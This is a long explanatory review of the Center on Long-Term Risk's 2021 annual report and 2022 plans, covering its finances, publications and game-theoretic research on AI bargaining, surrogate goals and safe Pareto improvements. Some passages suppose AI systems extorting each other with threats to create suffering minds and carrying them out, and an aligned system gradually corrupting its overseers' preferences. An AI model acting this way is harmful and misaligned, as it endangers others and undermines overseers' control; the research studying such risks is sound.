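# The Center on Long-Term Risk's Annual Report 2021 and its research plans for 2022

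## The report, the organisation behind it and its verdict on 2021

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a London research group that works to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, above all suffering that advanced AI systems might cause. Early in 2022 it published *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* on its website. Stefan Torges, a staff member, also posted the text as "CLR's Annual Report 2021" on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. The EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* page dates the post to 26 February 2022, the day before applications closed for the research jobs the report advertised.

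CLR's main message was that it was in a better position than a year earlier. It had better models of how AI systems might come into conflict, had helped a young research field grow, and had replaced some of the staff it lost. But it still did not trust any direct way of reducing the worst risks enough to put it into practice.

### The organisation

CLR began in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute. Volunteers did all the work in the first year, and expenses in 2014 were $28,422, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page. The institute was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity that had also worked on global health and animal welfare before it turned to suffering caused by AI. EAF had offices in Basel and then Berlin. Late in 2019 it moved to London with a team of six, mainly to hire more easily and to be near researchers there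 and in Oxford. The institute took the name Center on Long-Term Risk in March 2020, and by early 2022 the team had grown to about fourteen full-time equivalents.

The legal move took longer than the physical one. The Charity Commission's *Governance: Center on Long-Term Risk* page lists 7 July 2021 as the new charity's registration date in Britain. CLR's operations passed to it at the end of that year, though CLR's plans for 2022 still included finishing the transfer. EAF ceased operations in 2025.

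### The basic terms

An s-risk is a risk of events that cause a large amount of suffering relative to all expected future suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) describes s-risks a little differently, as scenarios in which a significant fraction of future sentient beings are locked into intense misery. The group thought such a lock-in would most likely involve transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

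S-risks could come from malevolence, accident or conflict. *Effective Altruism Foundation Plans for 2020*, posted in December 2019, singled out conflict, especially threats. An agential s-risk is one in which an agent causes the suffering deliberately. For example, one AI system could demand resources from another and threaten to create vast numbers of suffering minds if it gets nothing, because it knows that the other system's owners would hate this. If the other system refused, the first could carry out the threat so that its next threat would be believed, even though neither side wanted the suffering for its own sake.

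This is why a group concerned with suffering works on bargaining. Cooperative AI is research on making AI systems better at reaching outcomes that benefit all parties, and many of its terms come from game theory. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off.

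A small example shows the difference between an equilibrium and a Pareto-optimal outcome. Two shipping companies each let an AI system choose between an old and a new communication standard. Each company earns 3 if both systems choose the new standard, 1 if both choose the old one, and nothing if the choices differ. Both choosing the old standard is an equilibrium, because a company that switches alone drops from 1 to 0. It is not Pareto-optimal, because both companies would earn more with the new standard. Both choosing the new standard is an equilibrium and also Pareto-optimal. In this example the companies want the same outcome, but CLR's own research mostly concerned harder games, in which the players prefer different outcomes.

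### What CLR thought of its year

Senior staff wrote the assessments themselves. They asked whether CLR as a whole was on its way to having an outsized impact on research and on the people who matter for reducing s-risk, and answered that things had improved "across all dimensions".

The evidence for that answer varies a good deal in quality. CLR pointed to new game-theoretic models of conflict, which it expected to help it set priorities and explain its concerns to other researchers and to people at AI labs. The models were internal, so readers could not inspect them. A paper on normative disagreement (agents built to follow different ideas of a good compromise) had passed review at two workshops of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. CLR had also begun to treat coarsely shaping an AI system's values as a separate area of intervention. The aim was for the system to at least bargain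 cooperatively even if its makers had otherwise failed to align it. CLR thought the community of people concerned about s-risks had grown, but said it was going by impressions and had no hard data. Work on malevolent actors had largely stalled because a key researcher was ill for most of the year.

Most importantly, the assessment concedes that CLR's best candidate interventions remained "either indirect (such as doing more research or building capacity) or non-robust". By non-robust, CLR meant that the interventions needed more research before anyone implemented them, presumably because they looked good on some plausible assumptions and useless or harmful on others. Staff had spent part of the year discussing how efforts to shape the long-term future might backfire. So more than eight years after its founding, CLR had no technique it could recommend that AI developers build into their systems.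 That need not count heavily against it, since the systems it worries about did not exist in 2021. But "progress" in the report means progress in understanding, which is much harder for outsiders to check than a working technique.

### Twelve publications

CLR listed twelve publications by its staff. Sorted by subject, they do not match the priorities very well.

Seven concern forecasting, reasoning or agency. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote or co-wrote six, which is half the entire list. They include a thought experiment about having a trillion times more computing power, an argument against using GDP to measure how near advanced AI is, and a piece on the overused phrase "outside view". In the seventh, Alex Lyzhov explains why a well-known trend in the computing power behind AI systems is a poor guide to the future.

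The remaining five concern conflict, cooperation or governance. Jesse Clifton, who led the research group on the causes of conflict, wrote an overview of CLR's work on multi-agent systems and a post on weak identifiability, which occurs when the data are not enough to determine which of several models is right. Torges wrote about the coordination needed to prevent AI conflict, and Jia Yuan Loke about past cases of self-governance in risky technologies. The fifth item is the normative disagreement paper, the only one of the twelve that went through an academic venue. The others are posts on forums or on CLR's blog.

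None of the twelve is about Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds (ECL), the idea that if you help fulfil the values of distant agents who reason like you, this is evidence that they do the same for yours. Yet two of CLR's three research leads put ECL first in their plans for 2022.

CLR gave part of the explanation in a footnote to the Forum version. It thinks drawing attention to s-risks may do harm, so it leaves much of its research unpublished. It admitted that this makes an informative public review difficult. I don't think caution explains the whole gap, because CLR also had an ordinary backlog.

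In 2019 EAF had already listed written research output among its shortfalls, though it was satisfied with its internal drafts. At the end of 2022 CLR wrote that Kokotajlo and Emery Cooper, another research lead, had many ideas they had not yet written up.

### The communication guidelines

This caution went back to at least 2019, when EAF and Nick Beckstead, then a programme officer at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), produced a pair of guidelines on how to write about the long-term future.

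*EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019) addressed people focused on suffering. It warns that readers might conclude that human extinction would be good, and try to help it along, if they combine three beliefs: that the future will contain more bad than good, that one should maximise expected value by one's own lights whatever others think, and that one should act on one's ideas literally. The guidelines therefore advise writers to discuss practical ways of reducing s-risks without dwelling on how bad the future could be overall, to cite the best opposing arguments, and to put vivid descriptions of suffering in context. They also advise choosing honesty where it conflicts with cooperation, and recommend sharing riskier material among researchers as private documents, which is close to what CLR later did with much of its work.

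In return, the other document, Beckstead's (2019) *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, urged authors in the wider community to acknowledge that a future without extinction could still contain great suffering, and to flag assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject. Its endorsers included Open Philanthropy, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and William MacAskill.

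Critics thought the bargain was uneven. One commenter on EAF's plans for 2020 said that most people already regard astronomical suffering as terrible, so mentioning it is easy for them, while suffering-focused writers had to present arguments against their own moral views. EAF replied that both documents call for honesty and moral uncertainty, and that balanced writing persuades more people anyway.

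Funding made the matter more sensitive. In 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1 million over two years to EAF. It wrote on its grant page that speculative, suffering-focused work needs careful communication and "could be counterproductive otherwise". Knutsson (2019), a critic of the guidelines, had gathered from a conversation that the grant might not have happened without them, and asked Open Philanthropy whether it had made them a condition. By his account, it replied that it had nothing to add to the grant page. EAF openly cited the grant when describing the interest it expected the guidelines to attract from major funders. The grant and the guidelines were therefore clearly connected, but it is not known whether there was a formal condition.

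EAF had planned to reassess the arrangement at the end of 2020. CLR postponed the reassessment to 2021 and then, after talking to Open Philanthropy staff, extended its commitment until at least the end of 2022. It had not found the resources for the thorough review it wanted.

### Who checked the research

CLR evaluated its events more carefully than its research. Participants in two introductory seminars rated their willingness to recommend them at 4.7 and 4.8 out of 5, and summer fellows gave 9.9 out of 10 on a similar question. CLR had no systematic evaluation of its research, "especially from external peers". It had planned to fix this in 2021 but lacked the capacity. It added that its unusual priorities make the problem hard. This is fair, because a reviewer who does not share the concern with s-risks can check a proof but will struggle to judge whether it was worth proving.

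The EA Forum page lists two outside assessments of CLR from 2021, Nuño Sempere's "Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations" in June and a charity comparison by a writer called Larks in December. Both surveyed many groups and could not replace regular peer review. The annual report itself received no comments on the Forum.

A year later CLR said that it submitted articles to journals and conferences and asked relevant researchers to comment on drafts. Peer review had by then become part of its routine, but most of the work did not go through it. CLR also reported that it had not shared a significant majority of the conflict group's 2022 research with the intended audiences, and that the group's main public series of posts had attracted little engagement.

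### Grants made on CLR's advice

CLR's most tangible effect in 2021 may have come from advising the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a new grantmaker whose mission was to improve the quality of life of future generations. Based partly on this advice, which CLR had only started to give, CERR committed $15 million to establish the Cooperative AI Foundation and gave $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, led by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. CERR also invested in Anthropic, then a newly announced start-up and now one of the leading AI developers. CLR did not state the size of that investment.

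The Cooperative AI Foundation has since become a research funder, and in 2025 it published a long report on the risks that arise when many advanced AI systems interact. Three CLR staff helped set up the foundation, but it is not formally affiliated with CLR, and its mission is much broader than preventing s-risks. Conitzer's lab at Carnegie Mellon was still working on game theory for AI systems in 2025.

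CLR called itself ambivalent about its grant advice. It was satisfied with the size and rigour of its recommendations, but it had made no progress on comparing cause areas systematically and had mostly looked into opportunities that came up through its existing network. CLR was also advising its own main funder, CERR, which had given it grants of around $1.24 million.

### The finances

In early December 2021 CLR estimated its net assets at 2,073,000 Swiss francs, about $2.26 million at the exchange rate it used. It budgeted average spending of 236,000 francs a month for 2022. At that rate, its assets would cover 8.8 months.

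According to another footnote in the Forum version, that total included about 1.2 million francs still due from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker, and about 270,000 still due from CERR. Without these sums, CLR had 602,000 francs, enough for about 2.6 months. Counting promised grants is normal practice, and the 8.8-month figure was not misleading as long as both funders paid. Still, more than two thirds of the money depended on two donors, and CLR warned that it might face serious difficulties without CERR's continued support.

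In the review it posted on the Forum on 9 December 2022, CLR reported a short-term funding shortfall, which it attributed only to "recent events". It cut its original budget for 2023 by 30%, and staff took voluntary pay cuts. These savings were meant to make its money last six months, and CLR asked donors for at least $750,000 to make it last nine.

The group survived the shortfall. The Charity Commission's *Financial history: Center on Long-Term Risk* page shows that the British charity spent £1.72 million in 2022, £2.01 million in 2023 and £2.36 million in 2024. Its income in 2022 was £3.38 million, well above its spending, which seems odd given the shortfall, but some of that may have been money transferred from the Swiss foundation. By 2024 income had fallen to £2.31 million, slightly less than the charity spent.

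## Why capable AI systems might fail to reach a bargain

CLR's research on conflict starts from the old puzzle of why intelligent agents would ever go to war when they should be able to see that both would do better with a bargain. Suppose two sides want a resource worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a fight for it, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whether or not it wins. A fight is then worth 30 to each side on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than 30.

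Clifton's March 2021 overview for the Center on Long-Term Risk gives five reasons:

- Each side may be unsure how strong or determined the other is, and has a motive to exaggerate its own strength. If both believe they have an 80% chance of winning, both expect 60 from a fight, and no split of 100 gives each of them 60.
- A side may be unable to bind itself to a deal. If it expects to be much stronger next year, the other side has little reason to trust its promise not to reopen the question.
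- A side may misread what the other is doing and punish an offence that never happened. Clifton points to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged, correctly, that a warning of incoming American missiles was false.
- Both sides may commit themselves in advance to demands that don't fit together, such as 60 each. This is the crash in Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve.
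- An agent may not care about finding a deal, or may even want to harm the other side for its own sake.

Clifton treated the last of these as a possible failure of alignment. The other four could cause a catastrophe even between AI systems that faithfully serve their owners, so making each system safe on its own would not be enough to prevent one.

Clifton agreed that superintelligent agents will often find ways to cooperate, but he gave two reasons not to leave the problem to later AI systems on the grounds that they will negotiate better than people. Alignment might fail early, before anyone can ask well-behaved systems for help, and the first aligned systems will themselves have to bargain over what their successors should be like. The overview assumes rather than argues that catastrophic conflict is likely enough to worry about, and Clifton acknowledged that some very smart people disagree.

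### Two fair rules and no deal

Incompatible commitments can arise even when both sides want peace and know all the facts. In the example above, both sides would prefer either a 35–65 or a 65–35 split to a fight, but they still have to settle on one. Game theorists call this a bargaining problem, in which there are several Pareto-optimal equilibria and the players disagree about which is best.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied a small example in which two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

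A player who wants to be fair needs a welfare function, a rule that scores outcomes by combining the players' payoffs. Adding the payoffs favours Bach, with 5 against 4. Comparing the lowest payoffs favours Stravinsky, with 2 against 1. Multiplying the payoffs gives 4 either way, but the players can do better by letting a fair coin decide for both of them. They then get 3 and 1.5 on average, for a product of 4.5, the highest that any odds can give.

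All three rules have serious defenders. Suppose one company trains its AI system to maximise the sum of the payoffs, while another trains its system to maximise the lowest payoff. The first system plays Bach, the second plays Stravinsky, and both get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. The companies could prevent it by agreeing on a rule beforehand, and Torges's post on coordination between AI developers was about such agreements.

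The asymmetry of the game matters here. If the payoffs were (3, 2) for Bach and (2, 3) for Stravinsky, a fair coin would give each player 2.5, and every rule that treats the players alike would select it. Such rules also exclude some outcomes in asymmetric games. For example, none selects (1, 11) over (15, 10), so a player who insists on (1, 11) is not being fair by any impartial standard. But many asymmetric games still have several reasonable outcomes.

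### Experiments with small learners

Stastny and colleagues tested whether learning algorithms run into this problem, using two that were known for producing cooperation. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), each agent accounts for how its behaviour will change what the other learns. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat trains one policy to cooperate, by maximising a chosen welfare function, and another to punish. The agent switches to the punishment policy when the other player stops cooperating.

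The researchers used four games. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game each have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid, and a player loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of that player's colour. The other two were a repeated version of Bach or Stravinsky and a new, asymmetric coin game. In the new game, some coins give points only if both players step on them together. Always collecting these gives the highest total score but favours one player. Other coins belong to a single player, and the disadvantaged player can use them to catch up.

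Agents that had trained together generally cooperated. Agents from separate training runs, which stand in for systems built by different companies, still cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they followed the same welfare function, and much worse if they followed different ones. The LOLA algorithm takes no welfare function as input, but LOLA agents from separate runs of Bach or Stravinsky settled on different outcomes and failed to coordinate when paired.

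As a partial remedy, Stastny and colleagues built norm-adaptive agents, each of which has a list of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one of them. If the other player seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent picks again from its list. It punishes only what it takes to be real defection. The table gives the scores for tit-for-tat agents from separate runs in the asymmetric coin game. A score of 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the welfare functions, and 0 is a complete breakdown. The "equality" welfare function is the sum of the payoffs minus a penalty for inequality.

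| Row player's rules | Column player: sum | Column player: equality | Column player: both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

One mismatch between the players' rules scored 0.12. The score rises to 0.69 if only the column player becomes flexible, and to 0.91 if only the row player does. Different rules do not always lead to a breakdown, since the opposite mismatch scored 0.92 without any flexibility. The two mismatches probably differ because an equality-minded agent takes extra coins only when it is the disadvantaged player, and a partner that maximises the players' total payoff punishes this as cheating. With the rules swapped, neither player would take extra coins, so there would be nothing to punish.

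However, an agent that accepts either rule will end up following the equality rule whenever its partner accepts nothing else. This gives developers a reason to build agents that insist on one rule, and two such agents with different rules will again fail to agree.

The payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky show how much players can lose by being stubborn. The first player can get at most 2 against a partner that insists on Stravinsky, and it gets that by giving in. If holding out gave it more, both playing Stravinsky would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the second player can get at most 1 against a partner that insists on Bach. Two stubborn players can therefore get at most 2 and 1, and both would prefer the 3 and 1.5 they get from the coin. An agent designed to do better than this against stubborn partners would no longer be playing an equilibrium strategy, so others could exploit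 it.

The learners in these 2021 results were lookup tables and small neural networks that had access to each other's payoffs and could communicate only through their moves. Today's language-model agents can propose a coin flip in words, so the scores are a poor guide to how often such agents would fail. The trade-off between cooperating widely and being exploitable should carry over better, because it comes from the incentives, not the size of the network.

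### Misreading the other side

Agents can also fail to reach a bargain because they are wrong about each other, and observing each other for longer does not always correct the mistake. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* explains this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything.

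Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher then at DeepMind, gave a simple version in his newsletter. The pot is $10, and you have seen a responder refuse every offer below $4. It may be building a reputation to get better offers later, or it may have committed itself to always refusing unfair offers. Both explanations fit every game you have watched. If you now play the responder in a single game with no future ones, it will accept $1 if it was only building a reputation, but if it is committed, it will refuse and you both get nothing.

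Clifton's numerical example has a lower threshold. With the pot scaled to $10, the responder refuses offers below $2 because its dislike of unfairness and the future benefit it expects from refusing add up to $2. Observing more of these games can't reveal whether this is $1.50 of dislike and $0.50 of expected benefit or the reverse. In a one-off game, only the dislike matters. If it is actually $1.50, a proposer could offer slightly more than that and safely keep about $8.50. But a proposer who is 90% sure of the reputation theory, which puts the dislike at only $0.50, expects more from offering about $0.50, since 0.9 × $9.50 is $8.55. The responder refuses that offer, and the proposer gets nothing.

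Bargaining fails only narrowly in this example, since the proposer would make the safe offer if its confidence in the wrong theory were below about 89%. Clifton acknowledged that he had set up the example to favour failure. Observing the responder in anonymous one-off games would also show the proposer which theory is correct. But there may be no such games to observe in a high-stakes conflict, and an agent that benefits from looking tough has good reason to keep others uncertain.

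In *Collaborative game specification*, Clifton (2021) proposed that agents agree on a description of their situation before they bargain. Each agent reports its own model of the game. They combine the reports, for example by averaging the payoffs, and play an equilibrium of the combined game. He tried this on a version of Chicken in which each agent sees a slightly distorted copy of the payoffs. Without the procedure, the agents crash a quarter of the time.

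This procedure gives each agent an incentive to skew its report in its own favour. To discourage lying, agents have to walk away when the other's report is too far from their own. Honest agents whose estimates happen to differ will also walk away, so the procedure must sometimes fail. Agents could also agree on a model that is wrong. Two nuclear powers that both underestimate the rate of false alarms might conclude that it is safe to keep their missiles ready for immediate launch. Since the combined game can have several equilibria, the agents still need a common rule for choosing one.

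### Bargaining without agreeing on fairness

Surrogate goals do not require a common rule. Tobias Baumann, who developed the idea at CLR with Caspar Oesterheld, described it in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). Suppose you give your AI system the extra goal that nobody should press a certain harmless button. The system gives this goal as much weight as the things you really value, and it responds to threats against either in the same way. Someone who wants to extort resources can now threaten to press the button, which works as well as threatening an atrocity and is probably easier. If your system refuses and the other side carries out its threat, the button gets pressed and nothing else happens.

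A surrogate goal leaves the threatener no worse off. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), which applies the idea to agents built on language models, contrasts this with a commitment never to give in, which does hurt the threatener. But the surrogate goal has to be credible, since nobody will threaten a surrogate that they suspect the system doesn't care about. Baumann also pointed out that the threatener can still extort resources, so surrogate goals only address the damage from threats that are carried out. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, he added that a threatener may have private information about what it would lose by carrying out each threat, which makes it hard to design a surrogate that it will prefer to target.

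Oesterheld and Conitzer later generalised the idea to safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). An SPI is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken. The players first bind themselves to actions and payments that depend on what they will write, then write "Dare" or "Swerve" on pieces of paper.

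| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the SPI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The gains come partly from conceding, an option that the second player would never choose by default and that gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. If the first player writes "Dare" and the second writes "Swerve", the second concedes and the first transfers 3 to it. If both write "Dare", a lottery makes them crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

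The new game has the same strategic structure as the old one, so it is a fairly mild assumption that a player who would have dared before would also dare now. Under that assumption, two players who each expect the other to swerve can both accept the SPI, although they could never agree on who should back down. Not every game allows an SPI. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that SPIs were much more common if players could commit to paying each other.

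### Whether agents would use them

With funding from CLR, Vojta Kovařík published objections to safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) in 2021. CLR lists the objections on its page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Kovařík's main point was that an SPI works as intended only if everyone otherwise behaves as though SPIs did not exist. But if an SPI makes conflict less harmful, agents have a reason to bargain harder.

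He described bandits who rob caravans and might agree to use toy weapons, which the caravans would treat as real. Against real weapons, a caravan gets −2 if it resists and 3 if it gives in. Against toy weapons, it gets 9 if it resists and 4 if it gives in. A merchant who expects toy weapons will therefore order the caravan to always resist. Bandits who foresee this will go back to real weapons, and a caravan already ordered to resist will fight them.

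Oesterheld replied that he and Conitzer knew about this condition and that people can sometimes meet it. For example, two parties could send their usual lawyers to negotiate and pay them according to the payoffs of the new game, so the lawyers would have no reason to become more aggressive. Another commenter suggested that the caravan commit to whatever policy it would have chosen if only real weapons existed. Kovařík agreed that this would work. He did not see how people could make such a commitment believable, but he found it more realistic for very advanced AI systems. The remaining disagreement was mostly about how often the condition would hold, and both sides argued from examples.

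In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé asked when agents would choose an SPI for themselves. They used open-source game theory, in which the players are programs that can read each other's code. A "renegotiation program" first computes what would happen if both sides followed their default plans. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

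In one example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. The first time slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3 respectively, the third is worth 1 to each, and failing to agree is worth nothing to either. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot, no meeting takes place. With renegotiation, they can fall back on the third slot.

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that each player expects to do at least as well if it is willing to renegotiate, provided that it does not expect others to punish it for this. They also proved that, under similar assumptions, a player can secure at least the lowest payoff it gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the scheduling game, this minimum is 1 for each player, the same as each would get by conceding completely. In Bach or Stravinsky, it would be 2 and 1, where two stubborn agents might otherwise get nothing.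 The theory cannot guarantee more, because players may still fail to agree on anything better.

The proofs assume that programs can read each other perfectly and that everyone submits a program at the same time. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) set out what CLR still considered unresolved. The first problem is a more precise version of Kovařík's worry about higher demands. An agent might demand 60% of a resource whether or not its partner joins the SPI, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the partner would refuse. The partner loses nothing by joining, but the prospect of an SPI has already raised the agent's demand. Researchers have not settled whether an agent must also avoid this. DiGiovanni also reported a flaw in one of the 2024 algorithms. It offers the guaranteed minimum unconditionally, so a partner can bargain harder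 with little to lose. Making the offer conditional appears to fix this, but he had not yet confirmed it formally.

Agents may also insist on rival SPIs, which recreates the original bargaining problem. If its assumptions hold, the guaranteed minimum limits the damage. A later post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page adds that an agent might refuse an SPI to look aggressive.

CLR's other worry is that someone will rule out SPIs too early. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use them without anyone's help, but he isn't confident enough to leave the question alone. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid its AI system to change its own values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give that approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach a human. CLR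 also plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out SPIs. So far, its researchers have found that models mostly reason poorly about SPIs, even with plenty of background material.

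## What changed in the plans for 2022, and what came of the work on AI conflict

CLR's plans for 2022 differed more from its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* than CLR suggested. It presented them mostly as a continuation of existing research and pointed out only some of the changes.

| Subject | Plans for 2021 | Plans for 2022 | Did CLR announce the change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leadership | A new director on trial, and ideally a research lead for each priority area | Three research leads who set their own priorities | Yes |
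| Malevolence | One of two focus areas | No line of its own | It reported slow progress, but not that the subject had gone |
| Governance | First publications planned | No line of its own | No |
| Bargaining between learning agents | Build a research field around it | Narrower technical projects, some with language models | No |
| Shaping an AI system's values coarsely | Not yet a separate area | Research on where preferences for conflict come from | Yes |
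| ECL | "Acausal trade" named once as a possible research area | First on the lists of two research leads | No |
| Forecasting | Not mentioned | A continuing project of one research lead | No |

The new leadership structure accounts for much of this. Clifton ran a team on the causes of conflict, Cooper worked alone, and Kokotajlo had one research assistant. A subject that interested none of the three had no obvious place in the plans. CLR expected the structure to help it grow, but in his review of 2023, Clifton reported that CLR had gone back to a single executive director, himself. He stepped down in January 2025, and his successor on the research side, Mia Taylor, left that August, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025).

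CLR may have had a better reason for leaving field-building out of its 2022 plans. It had intended to give grants and build shared software for experiments on bargaining between learning agents. By early 2022 the Cooperative AI Foundation and Conitzer's lab existed, so CLR had less need to do this alone.

### Malevolence, governance and forecasting

Malevolence became a CLR topic in 2020 with a post by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann about dictators with narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits. For 2021, CLR planned to assess how important the area was compared with its other work and to write a post on how an AI system could come to prefer creating suffering. This work stalled in 2021 because a key researcher was ill, but that doesn't explain why the topic is missing from the 2022 plans. Clifton's group planned to continue part of it by studying how AI systems might acquire preferences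 that lead to conflict. None of the three leads took up the part about human dictators.

Governance work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) produced two posts in 2021, the one by Torges on coordination between AI developers and one by Loke on self-governance, in which private actors work together on a problem with little government involvement and no obvious profit. CLR notes in its summary of Loke's post that past cases that reduced the risks of a technology are rare. This is discouraging for any plan that relies on rival companies agreeing how their systems should bargain. CLR had wanted a lead and two full-time researchers for each priority area, giving governance as an example, but both posts came from people who also worked in operations.

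The forecasting work depended heavily on Kokotajlo. In one thought experiment, he asked readers to imagine that computers became a trillion times faster in 2016, and to estimate the probability that transformative AI would follow within five years from the ideas of the time. Someone who finds this very likely thinks that more computing power could be enough without new insights. Kokotajlo designed the question so that the answer could be used in an existing forecasting model. In another post, he argued that the brain's complexity and mystery are poor reasons for thinking that advanced AI must be far off.

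CLR's list of twelve publications leaves out "What 2026 looks like", which Kokotajlo also wrote in 2021. He wrote a detailed history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He did this to force himself to be concrete, since people usually invent the ending of such stories first and work backwards.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reported in December 2022 that Kokotajlo had left for OpenAI early that year, so it lost one of its three research leads soon after publishing the plans. The work that came closest to continuing his forecasting was Tristan Cook's modelling of when funders should spend money on AI safety and how likely a civilisation from Earth is to meet aliens. The second question matters to CLR because distant civilisations could be parties to a conflict.

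### When work on conflict makes a difference

The first priority of Clifton's group was to write up its understanding of agential s-risks more rigorously, partly so that outsiders could criticise it. The main public result was a series of three posts in September 2022. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) asked in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* whether such work adds anything to ordinary alignment research. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad abilities at or above the human level.

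They argued that two conditions are necessary. One is that AGIs will sometimes end up in conflicts that are costly by human standards. This could happen because at least one AGI likes conflict so much that no settlement would suit everyone better than conflict, or because the systems become able to start a destructive conflict before they become able to avoid one.

The other condition is that work on conflict must not be redundant with work on intent alignment, which means that an AI system is trying to do what its overseers want. This requires either that aligned systems could still get into conflicts their overseers would reject on reflection, or that it is possible to make a system less prone to conflict even after alignment has failed.

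The posts give reasons to think that all of this is possible. Two AGIs could in principle learn each other's commitments by inspecting copies of each other. But Clifton pointed out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that building a more transparent successor takes time, which a system in a race may not have. A whole civilisation's willingness to fight may also be so hard to summarise that others could learn it only by running simulations that take a lot of computing power. Better tools for making commitments can also do harm, because an agent may make more threats once its threats are more believable.

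An aligned system could go wrong by locking in a design that cannot solve these problems, or by gradually corrupting its overseers' preferences. A catastrophe could also leave no overseer able to correct the system.

The argument establishes less than its careful structure might suggest. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* assumes, as Clifton's 2021 overview did, that conflict is worth worrying about. It also acknowledges that doubts about the value of this work are mostly about quantities, such as how likely various conflicts are and how much good a given intervention would do, but the posts don't estimate these. They are a shortened version of a longer draft and, by their own account, contain few examples.

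CLR admitted that this series drew little engagement, although outside researchers had liked some of the drafts. On the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, the posts by Clifton and colleagues have scores of 16, 11 and 10 and no comments. On LessWrong, a larger sister site, one reader suggested stating the main condition with fewer negatives.

The series shaped what CLR worked on next. Its recommendations were research on where conflict-seeking preferences come from, and research to stop well-meaning AI systems from making disastrous commitments early on. The second recommendation led to the idea of an "overseer's manual", a set of instructions for the people who train and supervise advanced AI. In his review of 2023, Clifton thought CLR was ready to write basic recommendations on safe Pareto improvements and on leaving hard bargaining questions to wiser successors. In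 2025 CLR summarized the manual's material on acausal trade for collaborators and began drafting policies to propose to AI companies.

### Sharing secrets only with those who will not abuse them

The second priority was cooperation between AI systems that have private information but can inspect each other closely. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) starts from a case in which openness alone fails to prevent a war.

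Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. B has an 80% chance of winning if its army is strong and a 20% chance if it is weak, so a war is worth 70 to a strong B and 10 to a weak one. A thinks there is a 10% chance that B is strong. If A offers 70, it keeps 30 for certain. If it offers 10, a weak B accepts and a strong B fights, which gives A 82 on average, so A offers 10. If B is strong, they fight, which is worth 10 to A and 70 to B. Both would have preferred a split that gave A 25 and B 75.

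B could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also find its weak point, which is in one of two places. A would then offer B no more than the 70 B could get by fighting, and could also attack the weak point. A strong B therefore does better by keeping the inspectors out, so the war goes ahead.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional, using programs that can read each other's code. B's program reveals everything only if A's program is bound to accept the 25–75 split and leave the weak point alone. If A submits any other program, B's program reveals nothing and punishes A.

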